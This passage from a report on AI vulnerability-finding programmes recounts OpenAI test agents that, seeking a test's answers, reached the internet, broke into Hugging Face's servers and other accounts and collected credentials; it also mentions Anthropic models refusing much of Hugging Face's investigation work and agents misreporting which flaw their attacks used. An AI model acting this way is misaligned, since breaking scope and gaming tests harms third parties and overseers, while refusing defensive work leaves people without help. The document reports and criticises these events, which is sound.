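Anthropic has promised not to send large numbers of findings to a project without first trying to agree on a pace. It also says that a person has generally reviewed and confirmed each report. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without a check by the outside firms, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but Anthropic does not say how many did. If the direct reports were wrong as often as those the firms checked,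 about 190 would be false positives.

Human checks matter even for the best models. In an early part of the Linux project, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one assigned. A maintainer who fixed the assigned flaw would have left the one the agents used unfixed. OpenAI then added an independent check, and its researchers now review every attack, patch and severity rating before sending it to the kernel's developers.

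Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, mainly helps large organizations. It gave about 50 companies and operators of critical systems access to Mythos, Quartz reported. Volunteer maintainers were more likely to receive a report from Glasswing than to join it. At first, partners could not share their findings outside the program. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks, and Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had also been pressing privately for the change.

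Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits, offers maintainers more direct help. It begins with a conversation about the project's needs. Engineers then look for flaws with OpenAI's models, confirm the findings by hand, remove duplicates, and write and test patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaws. They also get ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's models and, under some conditions, the company's code-scanning tool.

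The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues and dozens of accepted patches. In an account that otherwise praised the models, OpenAI conceded that they "produce a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits therefore checked the reports itself instead of leaving that work to the projects. This is probably the most useful part of the scheme, because an engineer who throws out bad reports helps a tired maintainer more than credits for more AI output.

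The maintainer still has to understand each patch and is responsible for it afterward. Curl was one of the first participants, yet it accepted no vulnerability reports in July. The scheme is also small, with 65 projects by OpenAI's count, about a tenth of the 680 that have received reports from Anthropic. OpenAI also benefits, since participating projects learn to use its tools.

Projects with more people seem to be coping. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model*, Linus Torvalds wrote on November 8 that the Linux kernel's developers now seemed to be fixing flaws faster than people were reporting new ones, though he did not sound certain. Three days earlier, OpenAI had said it was still sending out reports from its Linux project.

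Anthropic's new deadlines will make the shortage of people to fix flaws more obvious. If maintainers keep fixing only a small share of reports within 30 days, Anthropic will have to publish large numbers of unfixed flaws or keep using its exceptions. Deadlines put pressure on companies with engineers to spare, but volunteer maintainers have limited time, so a few more engineers would help their projects more than a shorter deadline.

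### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill, though no one at OpenAI had told them to. They were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

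OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI patched the flaw they had used and reported it to the supplier, but testing continued.

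The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and reached credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what followed, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

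- **July 16.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.
- **July 19.** OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its own internal systems, and began revoking the credentials they had taken.
- **July 20.** It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face answered that it had already done so, because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realized that its own models were the attackers.
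- **July 21.** It said so in public.

Its first post gave few details. On July 27 Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account. The next day OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, disclosing that the models had also broken into four accounts on four other services. It did not name the services but promised to notify their owners.

In its full report, released on August 26, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

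### OpenAI's conduct and the rules for researchers

Bounty programs ask researchers to stay within scope, leave other people's data alone, stop once they prove a flaw and report it promptly. OpenAI's agents did none of this. They entered the systems of a company that had not agreed to the test, collected credentials and continued for four days. The Hacktron researchers who entered OpenAI's systems in the same month sent their first report within about five hours of taking over the forum's server and stopped testing that day. OpenAI criticized them for attacking a third party's server.

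The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one way, because Hacktron's researchers were aware of their actions, while OpenAI's staff did not know what the agents were doing. The agents also showed some caution. According to Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, they ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. But a researcher would struggle to convince a vendor that she had acted in good faith if she had left a tool running for weeks after it had escaped once, and then learned of the damage from the victim.

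OpenAI did better once it knew. It went public within a day, although people were already looking for the attacker because of Hugging Face's announcement. It also let outsiders examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they pointed out. Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI can rarely tell the public what the company made them leave out.

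The incident also led OpenAI to test whether its models attack only the systems they are allowed to. In one evaluation, a model has to attack one service but can also reach another that is off limits. Without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the forbidden service alone in 94.49% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in every test.

Seven in 10,000 is a good result, but these companies run many tasks. If each of the 2,308 leads in the Linux project had put a forbidden system within an agent's reach, that rate would produce one or two break-ins. OpenAI ran that work on isolated machines, as it was supposed to do in July.
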